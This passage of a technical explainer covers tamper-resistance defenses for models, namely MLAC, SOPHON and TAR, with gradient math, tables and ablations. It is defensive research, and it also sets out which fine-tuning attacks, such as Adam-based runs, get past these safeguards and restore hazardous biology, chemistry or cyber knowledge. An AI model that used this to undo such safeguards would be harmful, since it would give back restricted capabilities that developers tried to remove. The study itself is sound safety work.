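A similar simplification was used earlier in networks with hard thresholds, which output 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise. The derivative of a threshold is zero almost everywhere, so no gradient gets through it. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) describes the straight-through estimator, which Geoffrey Hinton had proposed in a lecture the year before. It uses the threshold when computing the output but treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient. The paper calls the estimator clearly biased, and notes that it gives the right sign for one layer of thresholds but not necessarily through several.

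To apply it to a fine-tuning attack, write the attacked weights as the original weights plus a displacement:

$$\text{attack}(\theta) = \theta + \Delta$$

If $\Delta$ is held fixed, the derivative of the attacked weights with respect to $\theta$ is the identity, which gives the first-order gradient again. Tamirisa and colleagues justify TAR's outer-loop gradient this way. One advantage of this view is that it doesn't depend on how $\Delta$ was produced, so the attack can use any optimizer or include steps that have no derivative.

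### A one-dimensional attack

A single weight is enough to show how far apart the exact and first-order gradients can be. Let the attacker's loss be a bowl with its lowest point at $\theta^*$, where the harmful ability is fully restored:

$$L_{\text{att}}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,(\theta - \theta^*)^2$$

The gradient is $a(\theta - \theta^*)$ and the Hessian is the constant $a$. Each attack step multiplies the distance to $\theta^*$ by $1 - \eta a$. With $\eta a = 0.05$, that factor is 0.95, and after 64 steps the distance is $0.95^{64} \approx 0.037$ times its initial value.

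Suppose the defender wants this loss to be high after the attack, and asks how it would respond to a small move of the start. If the start is a distance $d$ from $\theta^*$, the two answers are

$$g_{\text{exact}} = a\,(1-\eta a)^{2k}\,d \qquad\qquad g_{\text{first-order}} = a\,(1-\eta a)^{k}\,d$$

One factor of $(1-\eta a)^k$ appears in both because the attack has moved the weight to a place where the bowl is less steep. The exact gradient has a second one because most of any shift in the start is gone by the time the attack ends. Here are the values for $a = 1$ and a start 10 units from $\theta^*$:

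| Attack length | Exact gradient | First-order gradient | First-order divided by exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 9.03 | 9.50 | 1.05 |
| 8 steps | 4.40 | 6.63 | 1.5 |
| 64 steps | 0.0141 | 0.375 | 27 |
| 128 steps | 0.00002 | 0.0141 | 710 |

The first-order gradient has the right sign in every row, so the defender moves the weight the right way. But at 64 steps it overstates the benefit by a factor of 27. If the defender moves the start from 10 units out to 11, the first-order gradient predicts that the loss after the attack will rise by 0.375, but it rises by only 0.015.

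With a single weight and a fixed attack length, the defender could correct for this exaggeration by making $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ smaller. With many weights, no single constant works, because the exaggeration depends on how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose we add a second direction that is 100 times flatter, and the gradient at the end of the attack is equally large in both. After 64 steps, 97% of any shift in the starting weights survives in the flat direction and less than 4% in the steep one, so nearly all of the exact gradient lies along the flat direction. The first-order gradient has equal components in both directions, so it points about 43 degrees away from the exact one.

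The first-order gradient can even have the wrong sign if the attacker's steps are large. If $\eta a$ is 1.5, each step overshoots $\theta^*$ and lands half as far away on the other side. After an odd number of steps, the sign is wrong, and a defender who follows the gradient moves the starting point closer to the harmful solution.

### What the first-order gradient leaves out

In the bowl, the defender can do little. For the attacker to still be one unit from $\theta^*$ after 64 steps, fine-tuning would have to start 27 units away, and a longer attack would close that gap too. To do better, the defender has to find a region where the attacker's loss has a shape that is harder to minimize, and there the first-order gradient can be wrong in the other direction.

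Suppose a toy model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and outputs their product. The attacker wants the output to be 1, so the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(uv - 1)^2$. The gradient is $v(uv-1)$ for $u$ and $u(uv-1)$ for $v$, so both are zero at $u = v = 0$. An attacker who starts there and uses gradient descent stays on a loss plateau at 0.5, even though the harmful solution is nearby.

If a 64-step attack with the same step size of 0.05 starts slightly off the plateau, at $u = v = 0.1$, it reduces the loss to 0.010, which is almost complete success. If it starts at $u = v = 0.01$, the loss is still 0.452 at the end. The starting point matters this much because each attack step near the plateau multiplies the distance from zero by about 1.05, so a small shift in the start grows during the attack. For the start at 0.01, the exact gradient is 21 times the first-order one.

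So the first-order gradient was 27 times too large in the bowl, where the defender's move accomplishes almost nothing, and is 21 times too small here, where the move accomplishes a lot. Both errors occur because the first-order gradient holds the attacker's displacement fixed, so it leaves out how the defender's move changes the attacker's later steps.

The toy model also shows that a plateau can be a weak defense. An attacker who starts at 0.01 needs about 47 extra steps to reach 0.1, and from there the attack proceeds as before. Each further tenfold reduction in the starting value adds about 47 more steps at this learning rate, and fewer if the attacker takes larger steps. Real networks also multiply the weights of successive layers together, so the same mechanism can arise in them, but the numbers shouldn't be expected to match.

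### Whether this matters more for blocking than for helping

Training beyond the simulated steps helps the designer in few-shot learning but works against a defender. Finn and colleagues trained their sine-wave network to adapt in one gradient step, and it kept improving with more, because further gradient descent on the right task generally helps. A crude meta-gradient that puts the starting weights roughly in the right area may therefore be enough for few-shot learning, where fine-tuning will do the rest. It is less likely to be enough for a defense that an attacker will try to undo by fine-tuning.

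The argument that first-order MAML keeps half of the curvature effect also weakens. It holds if the defender's loss is minus the attacker's loss, since the two curvature terms are still equal on average. But Tamirisa and colleagues deliberately use an outer loss that differs from the attacker's, so the terms have no reason to match. The first-order method drops $\eta H_{\text{in}}\,g_{\text{out}}$, which describes how moving the starting weights would change the attacker's gradient. A defender who wants to make that gradient small or useless would want to keep this term.

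Longer attacks make the problem worse. *SOPHON* (2024), a method for making image models hard to fine-tune, simulates 50 steps, and TAR simulates 64. Nichol and colleagues write that MAML is poorly suited to problems that need many gradient steps, and their expansion gives little information about runs this long.

A simulated attack that succeeds can also leave the defender with very little gradient. Nichol and colleagues saw a version of this in few-shot learning, where FOMAML performed worse with more than four inner steps if the examples used for the outer gradient overlapped with those used in the inner loop. Changing the outer step size didn't help. They suspect that after a few steps on an example, its gradient no longer contains much useful information. Using separate examples for the outer gradient fixed the problem, so a defender should at least compute the tamper-resistance loss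 on data that the simulated attacker hasn't trained on.

Where the attacker's loss is completely flat, however, the Hessian is zero, every bracket in the product equals $I$, and the first-order gradient is exact. The first-order gradient could therefore be adequate for maintaining or extending a plateau even if it is poor at finding one. Defenders can also measure the loss at many points along the simulated attack, as *SOPHON* does after every step, and the first-order error is small at the early points, as the first rows of the table show. TAR also produced a plateau that outlasted its 64 simulated steps, so the approximation is good enough to produce some resistance.

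Training the same defense with exact and first-order gradients, then attacking both, could show how much the first-order version loses. Finn, Nichol and their colleagues compared the two only for helping a model adapt. Work on blocking adaptation took up the first-order gradient mainly for computational reasons. *SOPHON* uses it to reduce computation, and Tamirisa and colleagues use it because differentiating through the attack may not be feasible. Both cite Finn and colleagues for it. Henderson and colleagues, whose model was small enough to allow more than a first-order gradient, built their two loops with a software library made for differentiating through an inner loop. They varied the length of the simulated attack and found that it mattered a great deal, but this doesn't show how much the choice of gradient matters.

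It may be possible to get some of the missing curvature back cheaply. For any direction $\delta$ and small distance $r$,

$$H\delta \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + r\delta) - \nabla L(\theta)}{r}$$

so two ordinary gradients can stand in for a Hessian multiplied by a vector. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) uses an estimate of this kind in a defense for language models. Its objective penalizes similarity between the gradient on harmful data and the gradient on harmless data, and the derivative of that objective contains the Hessians of both losses. The estimate makes these terms affordable for a penalty computed at the released weights. Using it to differentiate through a whole simulated attack would still take one such estimate for every step, along with the weights at each of those steps.

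## 2022–2024: The first models trained to resist adaptation, MLAC and SOPHON

MAML looks for starting weights from which fine-tuning works well. Henderson and colleagues reversed that goal in a 2022 workshop paper and a 2023 conference version. They used the term task blocking for the problem of publishing a model that still does its intended job but gives no advantage to someone adapting it to a particular harmful task. One of their examples was a government that fine-tunes a public language model to identify dissidents. Until then, developers worried about such uses had mostly restricted access through interfaces and licences. Task blocking was meant to complement those restrictions by increasing the data, compute and skill needed for harmful adaptation.

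### What counts as a blocked task

An adversary can always ignore the published model and train a new one from random weights. Henderson and colleagues therefore measured how much better off the adversary is with the published model:

$$E_n(\theta) = M\big(f^*(\theta, D_n)\big) - M\big(f^*(\theta_r, D_n)\big)$$

Here $D_n$ is a set of $n$ training examples for the harmful task, $\theta_r$ is a set of random weights, and $M$ is a score such as accuracy. $f^*$ is the best fine-tuning procedure the adversary can find for a given starting point, so a larger search represents an adversary with more resources or skill. In a made-up example, fine-tuning on 50 examples brings the published model to 75% accuracy and a random network to 60%, so the published model gives the adversary a 15-point advantage. For a blocked task, the average advantage over several values of $n$ should be zero or less.

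This measure suits an adversary who has few examples and can't easily get more. If examples are plentiful, a randomly initialized network may learn the task anyway, so the published model mainly saves the adversary compute. For that case, Henderson and colleagues defined a second measure, the compute saved in reaching a given score, but left testing it to later work. They also assumed that the developer already knows which task to block and has data for it.

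### How MLAC trains the model

Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC) extends an older method, adversarial censoring, which attaches an extra output layer to a network and trains that layer to predict the unwanted attribute. The layer's gradient is reversed so that the rest of the network loses the information. Adversarial censoring acts only on the network in its current state and doesn't account for what happens after fine-tuning.

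MLAC uses a network with a shared body and two output layers, one for the wanted task and one for the harmful task. Each round begins with the simulated attack. The defender copies the body, attaches the harmful output layer, and takes $K$ steps on harmful data. It then measures the harmful loss $L_{\text{harm}}$ after each of these steps, on a separate batch of examples, and updates the original body:

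$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(L_{\text{wanted}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{harm}}(w_k)\Big)$$

Because of the minus sign, the update raises the adversary's loss, and averaging over all $K$ steps favors weights that keep that loss high throughout the attack. The first term serves as the retain loss and preserves performance on the desired task.

In the same round, the defender also updates the harmful output layer and the inner loop's learning rate to lower the harmful loss. The body therefore trains against an attacker whose starting layer and step size keep improving, which is harder than training against one with fixed settings.

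Henderson and colleagues computed the meta-gradient by backpropagating through the steps of the simulated attack. This was practical because they used BERT-tiny, a very small version of Google's BERT language model. It has about four million weights, so 16 intermediate copies take less than 300 megabytes.

Raising the loss is a flawed defense when there are only two possible answers. A network that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 has a very high loss, but anyone who notices can flip its answers and be right almost every time. To prevent this, Henderson and colleagues calibrate the adversary's outputs before computing the loss, rescaling them with multipliers between −1 and 1 chosen to fit the correct answers as well as possible. A multiplier of −1 undoes a flip. A multiplier of 0 gives both answers a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, so the calibrated loss can never exceed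 0.69 on the batch used to fit the multipliers. The defender therefore gains nothing by making the network confidently wrong, and can at best make its outputs uninformative.

### Blocking gender identification in biographies

The test used a collection of short professional biographies, each labelled with the subject's profession and gender. The aim was to keep the model useful for classifying professions while making it hard to adapt to identifying gender. On the original texts, a randomly initialized network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from only ten examples, so pre-training could add almost nothing. Henderson and colleagues therefore replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their".

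After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, Henderson and colleagues gave the adversary 20, 50, 100 or 200 labelled biographies. The adversary could fine-tune for up to 1,000 steps and try 50 combinations of settings, including which layers to freeze. It could also choose the settings that scored best on the full evaluation set, which a real adversary with 20 examples wouldn't have. The researchers repeated the search six times with different random seeds and subsets of the data.

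The workshop paper reports the results in charts, with accuracy on a scale from about 55% to 80%. MLAC reduced the adversary's accuracy to nearly that of a random network at every dataset size. Adversarial censoring made no visible difference to the accuracy of an adversary who fine-tuned. The other baselines were the ordinary BERT-tiny and a copy fine-tuned on professions.

The length of the inner loop mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues compared 0, 4 and 16 simulated steps, and 16 were enough to hold the adversary near the random network's accuracy, even though the real attack could run about 60 times as long. They concluded that the meta-learning was necessary. Calibration helped only modestly.

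This is some evidence that a short simulation can protect against a longer attack. But an adversary with at most 200 examples sees the same ones repeatedly over 1,000 steps, so the later steps add little new information. A long attack on a large dataset is a different test, which falls under the compute measure that Henderson and colleagues set aside.

The blocked model also kept the wanted ability, and classified professions better than an ordinary BERT-tiny fine-tuned on a few examples. Henderson and colleagues point out that this isn't surprising, since MLAC had trained the model on professions throughout.

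### SOPHON: alternating updates and losses that level off

*SOPHON*, by researchers at Zhejiang University and Ant Group, applied the idea to image models in 2024. It is named after a supercomputer that aliens use to sabotage science on Earth in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Much as in MLAC, the defense succeeds if fine-tuning the protected model on the restricted task takes the attacker at least as many resources as training from scratch.

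MLAC combines its two aims in one update, while *SOPHON* alternates between them, for 800 rounds in the default setup. In the first half of a round, the defender runs three simulated attacks of 50 steps, each on its own GPU. The attacks vary in step size and batch size, and some begin by replacing the network's last layer with a fresh one. The defender sums the losses measured after every step of every attack and makes one first-order update. The second half is an ordinary training step on the original task, to repair any damage from the first half.

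The main new element was the loss for the first half. SOPHON reports that raising the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, made training unstable. If $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that label's score has size $1-p$. This is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01, so the gradient grows as the network gets worse, and the loss has no upper limit. In the failed runs, the loss jumped abruptly or became NaN (not a number).

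The first replacement, inverse cross-entropy, is

$$L_{\text{ICE}} = -\log(1-p)$$

The defender minimizes this loss, which pushes $p$ towards zero. The size of the gradient is now $p$, so it shrinks as $p$ falls, and training can converge. The second replacement measures how far the network's predictions are from giving every label the same probability, and its gradient also shrinks as the predictions approach that target. In more than 200 runs with these two losses, SOPHON's developers saw no instability.

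The inverse cross-entropy loss needs correct labels, so it targets one task, such as guessing race from photographs of faces, and can leave other tasks on the same photographs intact. The uniform-target loss needs only the photographs and suppresses every classification task on them.

### What SOPHON resisted

SOPHON's main experiment used a network with 53.9 million weights, first trained on ten easy classes of photographs and then trained to resist adaptation to CIFAR-10. It was compared with a network trained from scratch, the unprotected original, and non-transferable learning, an earlier method that lowers accuracy on the restricted task without simulating fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 steps, where guessing scores 10%.

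| Starting point | Original task, before attack | Fine-tune all weights | Fresh last layer, fine-tune all weights | Fresh last layer, fine-tune only that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 62.7% | – | – |
| Unprotected network | 99.6% | 84.8% | 85.1% | 44.5% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 56.2% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 15.2% | 13.3% | 10.4% |

The attacker did far worse starting from the protected network than from random weights, and the network lost 3.4 points on its original task. Results were similar for four other restricted datasets, with 8.8% to 19.6% accuracy after the attack. On two of these, both digit datasets, accuracy stayed at 11.3% and 19.6% for most or all of the attack. Those are the shares of the digit 1 in the two test sets, so the network was almost certainly giving every picture the same label. Four smaller network designs, with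 9.6 to 23.5 million weights, also stayed between 11.9% and 18.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

*SOPHON* also covers a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise and is trained to predict the random noise added to a picture. To block fine-tuning on restricted pictures, here photographs of faces, the defender pushes the model's predictions on them towards zero. Since the noise has a variance of 1, a model that always predicts zero has a loss of about 1. The protected model's loss on the faces started at 0.990 and was still falling after 20 passes through them, from 0.750 after 15 passes to 0.705 after 20. A model trained from scratch reached 0.479. On the protected model's original pictures, protection raised the loss only from 0.478 to 0.500.

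### The optimizer that got through

The figures in the table come from a momentum optimizer, which takes steps in proportion to a running average of recent gradients. The developers had simulated attacks only with Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. When they tested the defense against five optimizers, it held up much better against the two momentum methods than against Adam and related methods.

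| Attacker's optimizer | From scratch, 20 passes | Unprotected, 20 passes | Protected, 20 passes | Protected, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.6% | – |
| Nesterov momentum | 62.6% | 84.9% | 10.4% | – |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

With Adam, the protected network's accuracy stayed at chance for the first ten passes, then rose to 23.2% after fifteen and 50.2% after twenty. An evaluation that stopped after ten passes, or about 2,500 steps, would have made the defense look completely successful. SOPHON extended the runs because of the upward trend, and after 50 passes fine-tuning with either Adam or Adadelta beat training from scratch. Results with Adagrad varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 points. If three runs out of five recovered to about 76%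 and two stayed at 10%, the average and standard deviation would be almost exactly those reported.

They consider these results a qualified success because, although the attacker ended 10 to 13 points above training from scratch, it needed about ten times as many passes. By their own definition, though, an attacker that beats training from scratch has partly succeeded, and the paper's reviewers raised the same point.

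The pattern looks like a loss plateau. Where gradients are tiny, a momentum method barely moves, while an optimizer that rescales them keeps taking steps of ordinary size until it gets out. SOPHON's stated aim is to trap the network in a "hard-to-escape local optimum", and Adam took between ten and fifteen passes to start escaping this one. Step size mattered too. With momentum and the largest step size tested, the protected network averaged 39.2% after 20 passes and the unprotected one 41.9%, and both varied enormously between runs. SOPHON's developers consider that step size too large for fine-tuning. That is fair for the unprotected network, which reached about 85% with smaller steps.

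Another set of results suggests that the protected network still had information about the restricted task. In the runs that varied batch size, its accuracy after the first pass was about 1%. Guessing at random, or always giving the same label, would score 10%, so the network had to tell the classes apart and avoid the right answer. The likely cause is the inverse cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the correct label has zero probability. This is the multi-class version of the flipped answers that Henderson and colleagues had guarded against with calibration.

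### What both left untested

Both methods worked on small networks. BERT-tiny has roughly 1/2,000 as many weights as the eight-billion-weight Llama model, and the largest network in *SOPHON* has less than 1/100 as many. *SOPHON* reports that the larger networks mostly kept more of their original accuracy, and suggests that size might make the two aims easier to reconcile. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from five networks within a sixfold range of sizes. MLAC's way of computing the meta-gradient also takes too much memory for a model of Llama's size.

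The MLAC and *SOPHON* experiments covered attack length unevenly. MLAC was tested against attacks of at most 1,000 steps on at most 200 examples. *SOPHON* was tested against attacks of up to 20,000 steps in one experiment, but those attacks used momentum. The runs that extended an attack beyond 20 passes over the data used the three optimizers with which performance had already begun to recover.

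The range of attackers was narrow as well. Henderson and colleagues left out attacks that train a small set of added weights instead of the model's own. SOPHON's developers tried one such method, LoRA, in a preliminary test and say the protection held, but give no figures. In both sets of experiments, the attacker's data came from the same collection as the defender's. Henderson and colleagues leave for future work whether blocking transfers to new but related datasets.

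Neither group tested whether users could still fine-tune the protected model for other harmless tasks, which is a major reason to publish weights. Both measured performance only on the original task, and both had trained on that task throughout.

Training from scratch was also a natural standard of comparison for these networks because it took little compute. One with 53.9 million weights reached about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 within five passes through the data. Training a large language model from scratch costs more than almost any attacker can spend, so a defense could fall well short of this standard and still be a serious obstacle. The defense would also have to work on a model that predicts text one token at a time, with no fixed list of labels to suppress. Tamirisa and colleagues later adapted both methods to language models, as MLAC-AR and SOPHON-AR, to compare them with their own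 method.

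## August 2024: Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) for language models

Tamirisa and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 1 August 2024. They knew of no earlier method for making a model that writes text one token at a time resist fine-tuning attacks. They chose Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is far larger than the networks that MLAC and *SOPHON* had protected. The final version, which appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, contains results from models they retrained because some of the data for the first release had been contaminated.

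TAR has two phases. The defender first installs an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to survive fine-tuning, and then trains the safeguarded model against simulated attacks. Mantas Mazeika, speaking for Tamirisa and colleagues in October 2024, described the method as adversarial training in which the adversary optimizes the model's parameters instead of its inputs. He called it "crazy and surprising" that this worked on large language models. The team built a separate model for each of the three WMDP subjects and did not report one that restricts all three.

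### Random Mapping, the initial safeguard

Each layer of a language model holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer adds to the list and passes it on, and the model computes its prediction from the final version. The list for a token depends on the words before it, so "culture" has different activations in a sentence about cells than in one about opera.

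Random Mapping scrambles these lists on forget-set text. Tamirisa and colleagues give every token a fixed random vector, chosen by a hash (a rule that always turns the same input into the same output), so a given token always gets the same vector. They then train the model to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{TR}}}\left[1 - \left|\frac{h_\theta(x)\cdot r(x)}{\lVert h_\theta(x)\rVert\,\lVert r(x)\rVert}\right|\right] + L_{\text{LM}}(\theta;\,D_{\text{retain}})$$

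Here $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations on the text $x$ in every layer, and $r(x)$ for the random vectors of its tokens. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost any other vector, with a typical cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value, so the first term starts close to 1. It falls towards 0 as training aligns the activations with the random vectors.

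Since $r(x)$ depends only on the token itself, a model that matched it perfectly would give "culture" the same direction in every sentence about cells. That direction would contain no information about the preceding words, leaving the model little to predict the next word from. $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set, and it preserves the model's performance on other text. The two terms compete because many of the same words occur in both sets and the model has to tell the subjects apart.

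### One round of training against attacks

The second phase starts from $\theta_0$, the weights that Random Mapping produced. Tamirisa and colleagues used 80% of each forget set for the simulated attacks and held out 20% for the tamper-resistance loss. Nichol and colleagues had recommended this kind of separation. Some of the biology text comes from a large public corpus in which a language model had labelled each passage as cell biology or not. The cybersecurity text consists of about 18,000 write-ups of hacking competitions, and the chemistry text is private.

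In round $i$ the defender does the following:

1. Copy the current weights $\theta_{i-1}$ and draw a simulated attack from a set of six, which differ in data and step size.
2. Run the attack on the copy for 64 steps, which produces the weights $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_{64}$.
3. Pause at regular points along the way, for example every fourth step, compute the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss at the current $w_j$, and add it to a running total.
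4. Discard the copy and compute the gradient of the retain loss at $\theta_{i-1}$.
5. Update $\theta_{i-1}$ with a weighted sum of the two gradients.

If $S$ is the set of steps at which the defender pauses, the running total comes to

$$g_{\text{TR}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(w_j;\,x_{\text{TR}})$$

where $x_{\text{TR}}$ is a batch of held-out forget-set text. For knowledge restriction, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is minus the entropy of the model's predictions, so it is lowest when the attacked model gives every token the same probability. The gradients are first-order, so the defender applies each one unchanged to the original weights. The batch $x_{\text{TR}}$ stays the same throughout a round, which removes one source of noise, since differences between the gradients then come only from the weights.

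The running total also saves memory, because adding up gradients as they are computed takes only one extra buffer the size of the model. With a small model, the defender could instead average the losses from all the pauses and take a single gradient at the end, but this requires storing the intermediate results of every pause at once, which isn't practical with eight billion weights.

### Many attacks from one run

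The defender's objective is an average over many attacks, so a literal implementation would run several independent attacks in every round. Tamirisa and colleagues instead run one 64-step attack and use its intermediate weights as the results of shorter attacks. The weights $w_4$ are the result of a 4-step attack, $w_8$ of an 8-step attack, and so on up to $w_{64}$. This takes 64 steps per round, whereas separate attacks of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps would take 544. They took the idea from snapshot ensembles, a technique that collects several models from a single training run.

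The attacks in a round are far from independent, though. They use the same data in the same order and differ only in length, so $w_{60}$ is the result of stopping the attack that produces $w_{64}$ four steps early. The data and step size vary only between rounds.

The paper uses $K$ for two different counts. In the algorithm, $K$ is the number of attacks sampled in a round. In the experiments, it is the number of steps in the simulated run, so $K = 64$ means a 64-step attack. The two counts are equal if the defender pauses after every step, because each pause supplies one attack. If the defender pauses at every fourth step, a 64-step run supplies only 16 attacks.

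Averaging along the run also reduces the error in the first-order gradient. In the one-weight example with a bowl-shaped loss, the first-order gradient at step 64 was 27 times too large. Averaged over steps 4, 8, ..., 64, it is 2.64, about twice the exact value of 1.23. The first four of these 16 steps contribute 58% of the first-order total, so with this loss the defender mostly learns to obstruct the beginning of an attack. TAR's entropy loss isn't bowl-shaped, so these proportions may not carry over to it.

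### The retain loss and the combined update

The retain loss, in the notation of Tamirisa and colleagues, is

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\,D_{\text{retain}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \big\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The first part is the next-token loss again. The second is the squared distance between the model's activations on retain-set text and those of a frozen reference model, $\theta_{G_0}$. Next-token loss depends only on the final prediction, so a model can keep its predictions roughly right on the training text while its activations change. Matching activations is a much tighter constraint because every layer must keep representing harmless text as it did before.

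It isn't entirely clear which reference model they used. The formula uses $\theta_{G_0}$, the model after Random Mapping, but the printed algorithm uses the original model from before the safeguard. The difference could matter because Random Mapping lowers general knowledge by several points. Matching the original model would recover some of that drop, whereas matching the safeguarded model would tend to preserve it.

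The update for the round is

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \eta\,\big(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,g_{\text{TR}} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,g_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds with $\lambda_{\text{retain}} = 1$. They set $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ to 4 for biology and cybersecurity and to 3 for chemistry. The outer optimizer is a variant of Adam, which rescales its steps, so doubling both constants would change almost nothing. The defender simulates 48,000 attack steps in total to protect one model. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and they recommend at least that much for running their published code, *tamper-resistance* (2024).

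### Results on restricted knowledge

The tests were 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 in each of the other subjects. Each attack ran for 500 steps, almost eight times as long as the simulated ones. Tamirisa and colleagues ran each attack three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. They compared TAR with RMU and with LLMU, an earlier unlearning method that raises the model's loss on the forget set. The last column of the table shows average post-attack accuracy.

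| Subject | Model | MMLU, before attack | WMDP, before attack | WMDP, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | No defense | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| | LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | No defense | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| | LLMU | 67.0% | 30.1% | 44.3% |
| | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
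| Cybersecurity | No defense | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| | LLMU | 66.1% | 27.6% | 41.3% |
| | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

All three methods look similar before an attack but differ afterwards. After the attacks, RMU's average margin over guessing in biology had recovered to 88% of the undefended model's, while TAR's was 22%. In chemistry, RMU's was 92% and TAR's 9%, and in cybersecurity, RMU's was 80% and TAR's 17%.

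TAR's chemistry score is slightly lower after the attacks than before, but this isn't evidence that the attacks removed knowledge. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and because WMDP has only 408 chemistry questions, a model that guesses on all of them will miss 25% by about two points by chance. The biology average is the least reliable of the three, because six of the 26 attacks brought accuracy back above 50%.

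Maximizing entropy directly on the released weights, without simulating any attack, has the same target as TAR's tamper-resistance loss. This lowered biology accuracy to 33.2% before the attacks and MMLU accuracy by only 2.3 points, but average accuracy after the attacks was 65.8%. So the resistance comes from maximizing entropy on weights that a simulated attacker has already trained, not from choosing high entropy as the goal.

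TAR lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 12.6 points in the biology model, 11.7 in the chemistry model and 7.5 in the cybersecurity model, or 10.6 on average. RMU and LLMU lowered them by about two points or less. The biology model's drop was about 30% of its original margin above the 25% expected from guessing.

Some of the test attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR, which makes the test harder than a fixed list of attacks chosen in advance. But the same people built the defense, chose the attacks and fixed the weaknesses they found.

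Tamirisa and colleagues also ran their adaptations of the two earlier methods. Reversing the sign of the attacker's loss, as MLAC does, made training diverge at many settings, so they capped the loss at 11.76, its value when every token is equally probable. With the cap, MLAC-AR scored 49.1%, 47.8% and 36.0% on MMLU for the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity models, all worse than TAR. Its post-attack accuracy was also worse, at 50.6%, 33.6% and 35.1%. SOPHON-AR ended between 23% and 27% on MMLU, about the same as guessing, so its low scores after the attacks are not evidence of tamper resistance. These comparisons are weak evidence of how well either method could work with further development, but they do show that neither transfers easily from a small network to a language model.

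### Fine-tuning the defended model for something harmless

Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether users could still adapt the defended models to a new harmless task, which the developers of MLAC and *SOPHON* had not done. They fine-tuned the biology and chemistry models on economics texts and scored them on MMLU high-school macroeconomics and microeconomics. The biology model's score rose from 59.7% to 64.7% and the chemistry model's from 58.6% to 62.8%. WMDP accuracy changed little, from 28.1% to 30.1% in biology and from 28.4% to 27.5% in chemistry.

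A model trained with TAR can still learn from fine-tuning, but the evidence is a single test in economics, a subject far from biology and chemistry. "Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" gives no economics scores for an undefended model after the same training, so it is unclear whether the defense slowed learning. A medical school or drug company would want to fine-tune on text much closer to the forget set, so a test on such text would be more informative.

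### Taking the method apart

Tamirisa and colleagues removed parts of TAR one at a time and repeated the 26 biology attacks on each version.

| Version (biology) | MMLU, before attack | WMDP, before attack | WMDP, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both, $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 1$ | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
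| Both, $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 4$ | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Without the simulated attacks, the model behaves like models trained with other unlearning methods. Random Mapping lowered the biology score by 43.2 points, but the attackers recovered 34.3 of those points on average. It also lowered the MMLU score by 7.6 points, compared with 1.5 for RMU.

Leaving out the initial safeguard, Random Mapping, hardly changes resistance, with post-attack accuracy at 35.5% compared with 35.2%. But the model then scores 47.3% before any attack, so someone who downloads this version and asks it questions gets better answers about the forbidden subject than the average attacker who fine-tunes it first. Random Mapping is needed to suppress that knowledge in the released weights because the defender computes $L_{\text{TR}}$ only on weights that have already gone through some steps of an attack, and neither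 term of the objective penalizes forbidden knowledge before then.

The last two rows show the effect of the weight on tamper resistance. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 1$, the second phase repairs some of the damage from the first, raising MMLU from 59.7% to 62.5%, presumably because the retain loss keeps training the model on general text. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 4$, the second phase lowers MMLU further. Going from 1 to 4 lowers average post-attack accuracy by 4.7 points and MMLU by 7.8 points. Tamirisa and colleagues treat this as the same kind of trade-off that image classifiers have between robustness and ordinary accuracy, and they chose the more robust setting.

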